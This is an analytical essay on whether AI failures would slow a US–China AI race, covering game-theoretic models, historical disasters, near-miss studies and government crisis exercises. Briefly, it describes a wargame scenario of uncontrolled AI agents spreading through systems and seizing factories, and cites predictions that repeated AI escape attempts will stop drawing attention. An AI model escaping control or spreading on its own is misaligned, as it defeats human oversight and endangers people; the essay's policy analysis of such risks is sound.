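Fast learning also doesn't necessarily favour racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. Restraint there means developing AI as fast as safety allows, so a company gives up very little by waiting if safety advances quickly. The two-state game above doesn't include this effect because it fixes the value of restraint at 6. If developers learn a lot from failures quickly, a government could also reasonably decide to wait for the lessons.

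### What if leaders are wrong?

Governments act on how much harm they expect from a failure, and they could be mistaken. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states choose based on the harm they expect from losing control, and the actual harm affects only what happens to them afterwards. When they expect very high harm, both pause. When they expect low enough harm, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In between, some cases are stag hunts, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does. In others, the leading state pauses but the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

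*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the people in charge can be driven to race by believing that the winner would end all rivalry or capture the gains from automation, even if they are wrong. A mistaken belief that failures will be recoverable can have the same effect.

Some leaders may not be considering how bad an AI failure would be at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He also said that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". The first remark fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both. The second implies that losing the race would be about as bad as anything could be. On that view, the severity of an AI failure hardly matters,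 and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the race the same way.

Most states probably wouldn't rank the outcomes that way if they thought about it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that they would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. This preference doesn't always favour restraint, because when the risk of destruction is low, seeing defeat as less terrible makes states less afraid to enter a race they might lose.

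Leaders may also have personal reasons to gamble. A reader's comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that superintelligence might let a leader avoid dying of old age. Such a leader might accept a risk that would make no sense for the country. The author replies that most government decision-makers aren't yet thinking about life extension, though some company heads may be.

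The two-state game shows how much governments could lose by overestimating how many failures are recoverable. Suppose both governments believe that nine failures in ten are recoverable, when in fact every failure would mean a loss of 50. Both race, expecting a payoff of 2.6, but their true expected payoff is −7.5, compared with 6 if both had shown restraint.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. If both governments believe that every failure would cause a loss of 50, when most are recoverable, and they trust each other enough to hold back, each gets 6. That is more than the 2.6 each would get if both raced. Each gives up only the chance to get 8.1 by racing alone, which it could have had only if its rival held back. A government that is unsure whether failures are recoverable therefore has a good reason to lean towards pessimism, at least while its rival might still hold back.

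A mistake by one government can be enough to start a race. Suppose China correctly believes that any failure would mean a loss of 50 points, while the United States wrongly believes that most failures would be mild. The United States races whatever China does. China's payoff is then −8 if it holds back and −7.5 if it races, so it races too, although it understands the danger. Racing gains China only half a point, and it would gain far more by convincing the United States of its mistake, since mutual restraint would be worth 13.5 points more to each of them than the race.

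## Would an incident change the incentives of states already racing?

An incident that made states expect a worse catastrophe might do little to slow the race, because a state that stopped would still suffer the catastrophe if a rival caused it. States would have more reason to slow down if the incident suggested that their own systems would not work, if it convinced them that their rivals would stop too, or if the harm fell mainly on the state that deployed the system.

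In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), the finance researcher David Tan argues that incidents will not matter much. He models two countries that are already racing, each deciding only whether to deploy AGI before the other does, whereas the countries in RAND's model decide whether to start hurrying.

### How a shared catastrophe cancels out

The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. With probability *π* the AGI is aligned and is worth *V*. Otherwise it causes a global catastrophe in which each state loses *D*. The leader pays *I* to deploy, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value if the AGI works. Their expected payoffs are:

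- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both, so it has no effect on which role a state prefers. As long as the follower's share is less than half, leading is better when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

Tan calls this value the *preemption threshold*. Above it, a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so.

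A state might also ask whether deploying is worthwhile at all. The leader's payoff is positive only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

This is the *survival threshold*. It does depend on *D*, because here the state compares deploying with a payoff of zero rather than with a catastrophe its rival might cause.

As an invented example, suppose that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 1 and the chance of alignment is 0.5.

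| | *D* = 10 | *D* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 2 | 2 |
| Survival threshold | 12 | 22 |
| Leader's payoff if AGI is worth 8 | −2 | −7 |
| Follower's payoff if AGI is worth 8 | −5 | −10 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*. A state in this region deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Doubling *D* makes both payoffs worse and widens the suicide region, but no state behaves differently because leading is still exactly 3 better than following.

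The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument about Washington and Beijing. A company would not normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might if the winner gained supremacy and the explosion would hit everyone anyway.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where both sides survive if neither strikes first, so a state that waits can expect a payoff of about zero. With the same numbers, its threshold for striking first would be 12 or 22, and would rise with the damage a war would do. Fear of a catastrophe therefore deters a state only if waiting would keep it safe.

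### States that think they are the safer ones

A worse catastrophe can even speed up the race if a state believes that its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. With *S* at zero, its preemption threshold becomes

(*I* − *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂)) / *π*₁

where *π*₁ is the chance of alignment if the state deploys and *π*₂ is the chance if its rival does. Suppose it puts these at 50% and 45%. Its threshold is 2 if a catastrophe would do no harm, 1 if *D* is 10 and 0 if *D* is 20. At that last point it would be willing to deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop its rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one.

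Tan calls this extra incentive the *saviour premium*. If each state thinks it is the safer one, both speed up, although they cannot both be right. Tan cites heads of AI companies who have justified competing by saying they would be more careful than their rivals.

The formula also works in reverse, though Tan does not discuss this. A state that put its own chance at 45% and its rival's at 50% would have a threshold of about 3.3 with *D* at 10 and 4.4 with *D* at 20. An accident at an American company could slow the United States if it led officials to believe that Chinese developers were more careful, but officials seem more likely to conclude that the American company had fixed the fault.

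These formulas explain Tan's prediction that a warning shot would change little unless it altered what the winner and loser receive. Suppose an AI trading agent caused a financial crash, or a system managing a power grid cut off hospitals to balance the load. Governments might raise their estimates of *D*, but *D* cancels out, so they would keep racing, or race faster if they thought they were safer than their rivals.

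The model also implies that evidence that failures are recoverable would not change whether states race, though racing would be less foolish. If states learned that the loss from a catastrophe would be 2 rather than 10, the survival threshold would fall from 12 to 4, but the preemption threshold would stay at 2. In the two-state game in the previous section, by contrast, milder failures could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The results differ because that game let both states hold back.

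### What if the rival would also hold back?

Tan calculates the follower's payoff on the assumption that the rival deploys. A state in the model can lead or follow, but it cannot choose an outcome in which neither state deploys. Tan defends this by saying that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of a particular race, but then Tan is assuming much of what the model is meant to show.

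Adding mutual restraint to the example makes *D* relevant again. Suppose AGI is worth 8, each state gets zero if neither deploys, and each has an even chance of leading if both try to deploy. Tan does not work out this case, but his payoffs give the following results.

| What a state does | *D* = 10 | *D* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 0 | 0 |
| Deploys alone | −2 | −7 |
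| Holds back while its rival deploys | −5 | −10 |
| Tries to deploy, and so does its rival | −3.5 | −8.5 |

This is a stag hunt, as is any race in the suicide region, because deploying there is worse for a state than neither state deploying, but better than following a rival that deploys. With *D* at 10, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that its rival will too. With *D* at 20, an 18% chance is enough. So an incident that made the catastrophe look worse would make restraint easier.

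Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating if the others do too, trust can be enough to bring about cooperation without any change in the payoffs.

The cancelling also depends on timing. Tan's comparison gives the leader and the follower the same chance of catastrophe, as if the rival would deploy at the same moment. But in his model the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research (*π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time and *λ* is how fast researchers learn). Suppose the rival needs 50% longer before it can deploy. By then the chance of alignment would have risen from 50% to about 65%. A state that waited would lose the race but face a smaller risk. Its preemption threshold would be about 5 with *D* at 10 and about 8 with *D* at 20, so a worse catastrophe would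 deter it even if it was sure that the rival would eventually deploy. This calculation, too, extends Tan's model, and it assumes that the rival uses the extra time for safety research.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Racing to Ruin* that shared danger can also shorten a race when rivals respond to one another. In their model, two companies each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. While either continues, a disaster could end both companies' income. If each can see at once when the other stops, a higher risk lowers the limit beyond which neither will go. The disaster is shared, like Tan's, but it doesn't cancel out, because a company that stops can lead its rival to stop too, which ends the risk. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

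### An incident that lowers the chance of success

An incident may also convince a state that its AGI is less likely to be aligned, which does affect the preemption threshold. In the example, if the estimated chance of alignment fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold would rise from 2 to 4. Tan's paper gives the formula but not this calculation.

The threshold rises because the prize is less likely to materialise, not because the state is more afraid of a catastrophe. A state that valued AGI at 3 would now stop, but one that valued it at 8 would continue until it put the chance of alignment below 12.5%, and one that valued it at 100 would continue until it put the chance below 1%. Governments that expect AGI to decide who dominates the world are therefore the least likely to stop for this reason. The survival threshold would also rise, from 12 to 34 with *D* at 10, so many of the states that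 continued would be making a worse bet than before.

Repairs after an incident can then undo the caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy the most powerful version of a technology they can build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait until they understand it better. A disaster harms both. In one example, one state is ahead and losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. Both states deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both can wait, and they use only the safer version if the state that is behind catches up.

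If an incident raised the states' estimate of the risk from 15% to 25%, they might stop deploying their most powerful systems. If engineers then brought the risk back down to 15%, the states would resume deployment, and the total risk might be higher than if nobody had made the repair. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. Safety research can still help, because beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues describe the least risky outcome that the incentives allow, so the actual risk could be higher.

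### When the deployer bears the cost

A cost that falls only on the state that deploys does not cancel out. Suppose that a misaligned system would cost its deployer an extra 10 and its rival nothing. In the example, the preemption threshold would rise from 2 to

(1 + 0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 12

Tan derives this formula for fines. Applying it to the direct damage from an accident extends his model and gives a strange result. A shared loss of 1,000 would leave the threshold at 2, while a private loss of 10 would raise it to 12. A state might therefore be more cautious about an accident that would wreck only its own banking system than about one that would destroy the whole world.

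A contained failure may stay in one country, so recoverable failures are more likely than terminal ones to cause private losses and could therefore encourage restraint. But the two best-known incidents of 2026 mainly harmed outsiders. The Hugging Face attack hurt another company, and the Medicare breach hurt Australia, which is not one of the states leading the race. Neither payoff in Tan's model includes harm to outsiders unless someone makes the deployer pay for it.

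If a failure harms the two sides unequally, only the difference between their losses affects the threshold. A deployer that controls the data centres might limit the damage at home and lose 9 when its rival loses 10. The threshold would then fall from 2 to 1, because each state would lose less from its own accident than from its rival's. Tan assumes equal losses and leaves unequal ones for later research.

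### Could liability or a shared prize bind states?

Tan's first remedy is to impose a private cost on developers by law. A developer would have to deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI, and would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would apply whether or not a catastrophe followed, because nobody would survive a terminal one to collect it.

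In the example with *D* at 10, a liability of 10 would raise the preemption threshold to 12. Tan recommends twice *D*, or 20, because each state would lose 10 in a catastrophe. A liability of 20 would raise the threshold to 22, the same threshold that someone deciding for both states would use. Tan's formula applies the penalty only if the AGI is misaligned, but under his proposal the developer would lose its deposit for any uncertified deployment. If the developer were certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 10 would be enough to raise the threshold to 22 in this example.

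Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The proposal is more realistic for severe but survivable failures, whose cost is finite. Even a smaller deposit would raise the threshold somewhat. A government could require deposits from its own companies, as regulators already do in other dangerous industries. But if only the United States did so, its threshold would be 12 while China's would still be 2, and China would deploy first at any value in between. Both governments would have to adopt the rule, and each would need to check that the other was enforcing it.

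The deposit probably could not constrain a government that was deploying AGI itself. No court has authority over the United States and China, and neither would readily leave a huge sum where the other could seize it. Tan concedes that a state might treat the lost deposit as a reasonable price for total dominance.

His second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a *windfall clause*, a treaty that would give the loser part of the profits from AGI. The share would have to be large, because giving the follower a quarter of the value would raise the threshold in the example only from 2 to 4. Raising it to 22 would take a share of about 45%. With an equal split, neither state would want to pay for deployment just to come first.

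A promise to share the gains from AGI would be least credible when those gains were largest. If AGI gave the winner a decisive military advantage, the loser could not force the winner to share. A state that expected the winner to break its promise would expect to receive nothing and would race as before.

States might do better to share benefits during the race instead of after it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can enforce itself if both states gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the states is moderate. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, since states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and received help with peaceful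 nuclear technology. A pact like this seems more likely to bind a state well behind the leaders than two states that each expect to win.

### What rivals learn about each other

An incident may also reveal how capable each side is, which could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on how close it is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that choose how much effort to put into safety, which reduces their performance in the race. The winner deploys the technology, and a disaster would harm both states. A state that learns it is far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing, while states that learn they are nearly level put less effort into safety to try to win.

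The effect is strongest when the better performer always wins. Suppose losing the race is 90% as bad as a disaster, and the lead is measured on the same scale as safety effort. A leader with a lead of 0.9 can deploy with no risk of disaster. The leader accepts a 50% risk if its lead is 0.45, and a 90% risk if its lead is 0.09.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is generally safer than secrecy, because it discourages states that are far behind from taking big risks. Secrecy is safer when a small lead almost guarantees victory and the states are bitter rivals. They expect this to happen late in a race, once researchers know what it takes to succeed. An incident might therefore make a race safer if it came early and revealed a wide gap, but much more dangerous if it came late and showed that two states were nearly even.

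In this model, unlike in Tan's, the race never becomes less safe on average when a disaster would do more harm, and it can become safer. States choose how carefully to build, and a state's own care protects it if it wins, so it gains more from being careful when a disaster would be worse. In Tan's model, states choose only whether to deploy first, at a given level of risk.

The historical evidence for these effects is mixed. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, quickly built its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that reliable information might have prevented the race. But by 1961 American officials knew they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and the United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The information might have had more effect before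 the programme began.

Rivals also need to know whether the other side has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that if detecting this takes too long, two companies may race until disaster, even though each would stop if the other did. Faster detection usually helps, but it can do harm when trust is limited, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. In one of their examples, a company believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. Once detection reaches a certain speed, the two can no longer agree to stop on the same date, and detection has to become about four times faster before either is willing to stop first.

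In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that hide their newest models until release. The longer a company hides a model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, the companies can therefore keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short, but if the risk is high enough, they can do so however long it is. An incident that convinced them that the danger was very high could make restraint possible even if they still hid new models before release.

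Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race, when a state can confirm that its rival is years from deploying AGI and take its time. He expects it to cause trouble near the end, because a state that learns its rival is weeks away may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore wants states to combine monitoring with a shared prize.

### Safety warnings as news of progress

A warning about a dangerous AI system can also lead a rival to think it is falling behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but competitors also learned from it that such a model was possible.

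In Ding's model, one laboratory has proof of a dangerous capability, and a rival decides whether to speed up. A warning from the laboratory makes the rival more worried about an accident, but also makes it think the laboratory is more advanced, because advanced systems produce dangerous findings more often. If the second effect is strong enough, the rival sometimes speeds up even though it fully believes the warning. Laboratories with a valuable lead therefore have the most reason to withhold warnings.

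Voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward is that others can protect themselves, because a laboratory that would suffer from the accident has no reason to issue a warning that makes it more likely. Outside rewards for reporting can change this. In Ding's numerical example, a moderate reward leads the rival to speed up after about 61% of warnings, and the overall risk falls slightly. With a larger reward, the rival speeds up after every warning and the risk rises.

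A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem works much better. When Ding adds one to the example with the moderate reward, the rival speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. Governments could set up something similar for AI incidents, so that power companies and hospitals could protect themselves without the developer publicly revealing what its system can do. But two states trying to stop together each need to know what the other is building, and a confidential channel would hide some of that.

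## What do past disasters and crisis exercises suggest states would do?

After most past disasters, governments have kept the dangerous technology and tried to make it safer. In five well-documented cases since 1962, rivals gave something up together only once, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and they still went on building nuclear weapons. Experiments on near misses and exercises with officials are weaker evidence, but they also suggest that a state that survived a loss of control might prefer better defences to a slowdown.

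### Five cases

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war over the next 13 days. Messages between their leaders took hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. That August they joined Britain in signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a partial one less than two months before the crisis.

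The treaty still allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before. The American stockpile grew from about 25,500 warheads in 1962 to about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet one from roughly 3,300 to 8,300. China never signed and exploded its first bomb in 1964. Five years may be too short to judge by, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so a ten-year wait for limits on AI would be much more dangerous.

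In March 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators let a reactor core partly melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and nobody died in the accident. The American regulator issued no new operating licences for almost a year. A presidential commission criticised the operators' training and the regulator, and the industry founded its own inspection body. Utilities also stopped ordering reactors, but orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978.

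Other countries' responses varied. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, with 2010 as the target date, but Sweden still runs reactors. France got less than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 1979 and more than half in 1984. In 1983 the Soviet Union started up the Chernobyl reactor that exploded three years later.

The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. By September governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring states to give early notice of accidents that might affect other countries and one on emergency assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years. Governments did not agree about nuclear power itself. Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990, while France and Japan kept building.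 The Soviet Union modified its reactors and later cancelled several planned plants, but it restarted another reactor at Chernobyl within six months of the explosion.

Some biologists make viruses more dangerous or more contagious to study them, which is one kind of *gain-of-function research*. In 2014, lapses at American government laboratories raised concern about such work. One laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with reviews of individual projects.

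This is the clearest slowdown of the five because some researchers stopped work. It was also easy to achieve, since few projects were involved and no rival state stood to gain much from continuing.

COVID-19 had led to about 15 million more deaths than normal by the end of 2021, according to the World Health Organization. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that a laboratory had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest research. They found in August 2025 that such research continued "largely unfettered" around the world. They acknowledge that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for it, and President Trump had ordered a suspension of federal funding in May 2025. But his order came five years after the pandemic began and bound only one country. Governments also took until that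 month to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left the rules for sharing dangerous viruses and the resulting vaccines for later.

### What the stronger responses had in common

Responses tended to be stronger when the harm was visible, its cause was agreed, someone had already proposed a remedy, and governments would lose little by accepting it. The table applies these conditions to the main remedy in each case.

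| Case and remedy | Visible harm | Agreed cause | Remedy already proposed | Little lost by accepting it | Did rivals slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis: test ban | Fear of war, and fallout from earlier tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, since underground tests continued | They moved tests underground but built more weapons |
| Three Mile Island: stricter rules | Public alarm, no deaths | Mostly | Partly | Yes, since orders had already collapsed | No |
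| Chernobyl: notification treaty | Deaths and contamination | A reactor, though experts disputed the fault | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2014 laboratory lapses: funding pause | Possible exposures, no outbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No matching pause abroad |
| COVID-19: limits on virus research | Millions of deaths | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Visible harm seems to influence governments less than one might expect. The United States paused virus research after lapses that killed nobody, but did much less about the same research in the years after a pandemic that killed millions. Harm draws attention to a problem, but to act on it, governments have to connect the harm to something they can restrict.

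That connection was missing after COVID-19 because scientists and governments still disagreed about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Agreement doesn't need to be very detailed. In 1986 Soviet experts mostly blamed Chernobyl's operators, and in 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers put more of the blame on the reactor's design. States were able to make the notification treaty in the meantime because everyone agreed that a reactor had exploded.

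Governments can also act forcefully when they have the cause wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although the terrorists who organised the attacks were based mainly in Afghanistan. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an opening. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if the system responsible was far from superintelligent. This would require politicians who already wanted a ban.

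Governments do not always need a remedy ready in advance. In early 2020, many locked down whole countries within weeks, although few pandemic plans had called for this. These were emergency measures, and most governments had lifted them within two years. A ready proposal probably matters more for permanent rules, because these take longer to negotiate and governments must adopt them before the public loses interest.

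Germany is the best counterexample to the claim that states stop only when they would lose little by stopping. Nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of its electricity when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last in 2023. The cost was considerable, but Germany could generate or buy electricity in other ways, and no rival gained a military advantage over it. A government that expects AI to determine who dominates the world would give up far more by stopping.

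Five hand-picked cases can't show which conditions cause a strong response. Only the Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between rivals over the technology itself, and it suggests that a strong response also requires each side to be able to check on the other. The United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's atmospheric tests from a distance, but they left underground tests out of the treaty, largely because they could not agree on inspections. For AI, this suggests that states would first restrict the activities that are easiest to observe from outside, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

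### What people learn from a lucky escape

Most recoverable AI incidents so far have done modest harm, so people may react to them more like near misses than like disasters. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. People who hear about one often take more risk afterwards.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to success, some that they had led to failure, and some that only luck had prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose project failed.

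In a second set of studies, participants ran the daily operations of a Mars rover and decided how much risk to take with its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often, although its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Similarly, a minister could accept an expert's figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe and still feel less worried after a few harmless incidents.

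The same effect appears with hurricanes. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes an experiment in which about 100 people imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area. The researchers told one group nothing about past near misses, another that one had happened the previous year, and a third that they had happened in each of the past three seasons. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports that participants who knew of near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. In a second experiment, such people were also less willing to evacuate. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports similar results for specialists in risk and natural disasters.

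Surviving a danger can justify some increase in confidence, depending on what people count as the evidence. Suppose a laboratory's AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. In each test, a dangerous system has a 50% chance of a near miss and a 10% chance of a disaster. A fairly safe system has a 5% chance of a near miss and a 1% chance of a disaster. The laboratory runs one test, which ends in a near miss.

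| How the laboratory records the test | Chance that the system is dangerous | Chance of disaster in the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 5.5% |
| "No disaster" | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48% | 5.3% |
| "Near miss" | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 91% | 9.2% |

These figures are invented, but the two ways of recording the test resemble two ways people interpret real near misses. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

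Whether a near miss makes people more cautious often depends on whether they can see signs of harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* that a near miss with no bad consequences made people more optimistic and less likely to protect themselves, although their general appetite for risk stayed the same. A near miss with obvious harm did not have this effect. An AI agent that reached a hospital's controls and did nothing might reassure officials, while one that briefly cut the lights in a ward might frighten them, even if both had the same access.

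Evidence from real disasters is more mixed. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after many people there had evacuated, but a study that Dillon describes in *Close encounters* found that the false alarm played only a minor role in whether they left for Hurricane Fran later that year. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents saw less risk after a fire narrowly missed them, yet planned to take more precautions, perhaps because the close call reminded them of jobs they had been putting off.

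Airlines also learn from close calls, though Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports that they could do better. Aviation has an official definition of a near miss and investigators to examine what happened, which makes it harder to credit skill when luck prevented an accident. Governments have nothing comparable for AI, and Somani and colleagues found that they also lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

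None of the experiments tested heads of government deciding whether to race. An experienced minister has advisers, and domestic rivals eager to point out mistakes. But repeated incidents could make people used to the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a slightly more serious escape attempt by an AI system won't be news if the papers have already covered an earlier one. People see the first attempt as unimportant because the system is weak, and then they are too used to such attempts to take later ones seriously.

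### What officials chose in exercises

In RAND's exercise about a cyberattack of unknown origin, participants wanted to work with China once they learned that a rogue AI was responsible, but their main proposals did not include slowing AI development. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. They report 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of people with government experience.

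Each run lasted two hours. In the scenario, the cyberattack took over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

All four groups then looked for ways to attack the agents, suggesting options from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital, and thought it would help to set up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis. This is encouraging because it suggests that American officials can see a rogue AI as a shared threat even while the two countries are rivals.

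But participants wanted cooperation to stop the agents already loose. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that participants wanted. None is a pause in AI development, although the organisers had asked how to prevent another attack. One plan is for keeping AI research going during a cyberattack. In every run, at least some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI attacks.

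A later RAND exercise had a similar emphasis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 officials and experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The scenario concerned misuse of AI rather than loss of control, but it assumed that a disaster in one place would not stop others from seeking similar weapons.

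These exercises are a weak guide to what governments would do. Participants had two hours and no need to prepare, and nobody would lose an election over their choices. Everyone in the rogue AI exercise played on the American side, so it provides no evidence of how China would respond to an American offer. Participants wanted to cooperate with China largely because they were sure it was not responsible, but the organisers had told them after one game week that AI agents were to blame. In a real crisis, investigators might still be arguing about the cause at that point.

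RAND presents the exercises as a way to explore a problem and find gaps in preparation, and they are probably more reliable for that purpose. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge and found that they would run short of protective equipment. Both problems recurred in 2020. The exercise was a good guide to where the government would struggle, but not to the political decisions that followed, such as the lockdowns.

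RAND may eventually have enough data for firmer conclusions. Girven, who works on the programme, said its staff had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. If dozens of groups facing the same incident all declined to slow down, that would be stronger evidence than four groups doing so. Exercises in which a second team played China and could accept or reject a pause would be even more useful.

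### How an incident could speed up a race

A country that loses control of an AI may blame its rival. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, participants said that a Chinese cyberattack would be an act of war, and uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses. A government that wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI would probably build military AI faster, and China would see the build-up without knowing that a mistake had caused it.

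COVID-19 shows how a dispute over blame can prevent an investigation that might have settled it. In April 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the virus. China then put heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially for unrelated reasons. American and Chinese officials accused each other's countries of starting the pandemic. An AI incident could leave better evidence than a virus does, since developers keep records of what their systems do. But a government would have to let outsiders see those records, and it might refuse if they revealed how advanced its models were.

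Fear of falling behind could also speed up a race after an accident, even when everyone agrees on the cause. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and an accident forces them to stop for six months while they find the fault. If Chinese companies continue, the lead shrinks to three months. American leaders may then want to make up the lost time, and China may push harder because it can now hope to win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that are nearly level put less effort into safety. So both countries could end up less cautious after the pause than they were before the accident.

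A shared pause would avoid this, because the gap would stay at nine months. China would be more likely to agree if its own systems had the same fault. If it thought the fault was limited to American companies, it would see little reason to give up a chance to catch up. An accident that hurts one country might therefore make that country more cautious but its rival less willing to join a slowdown.

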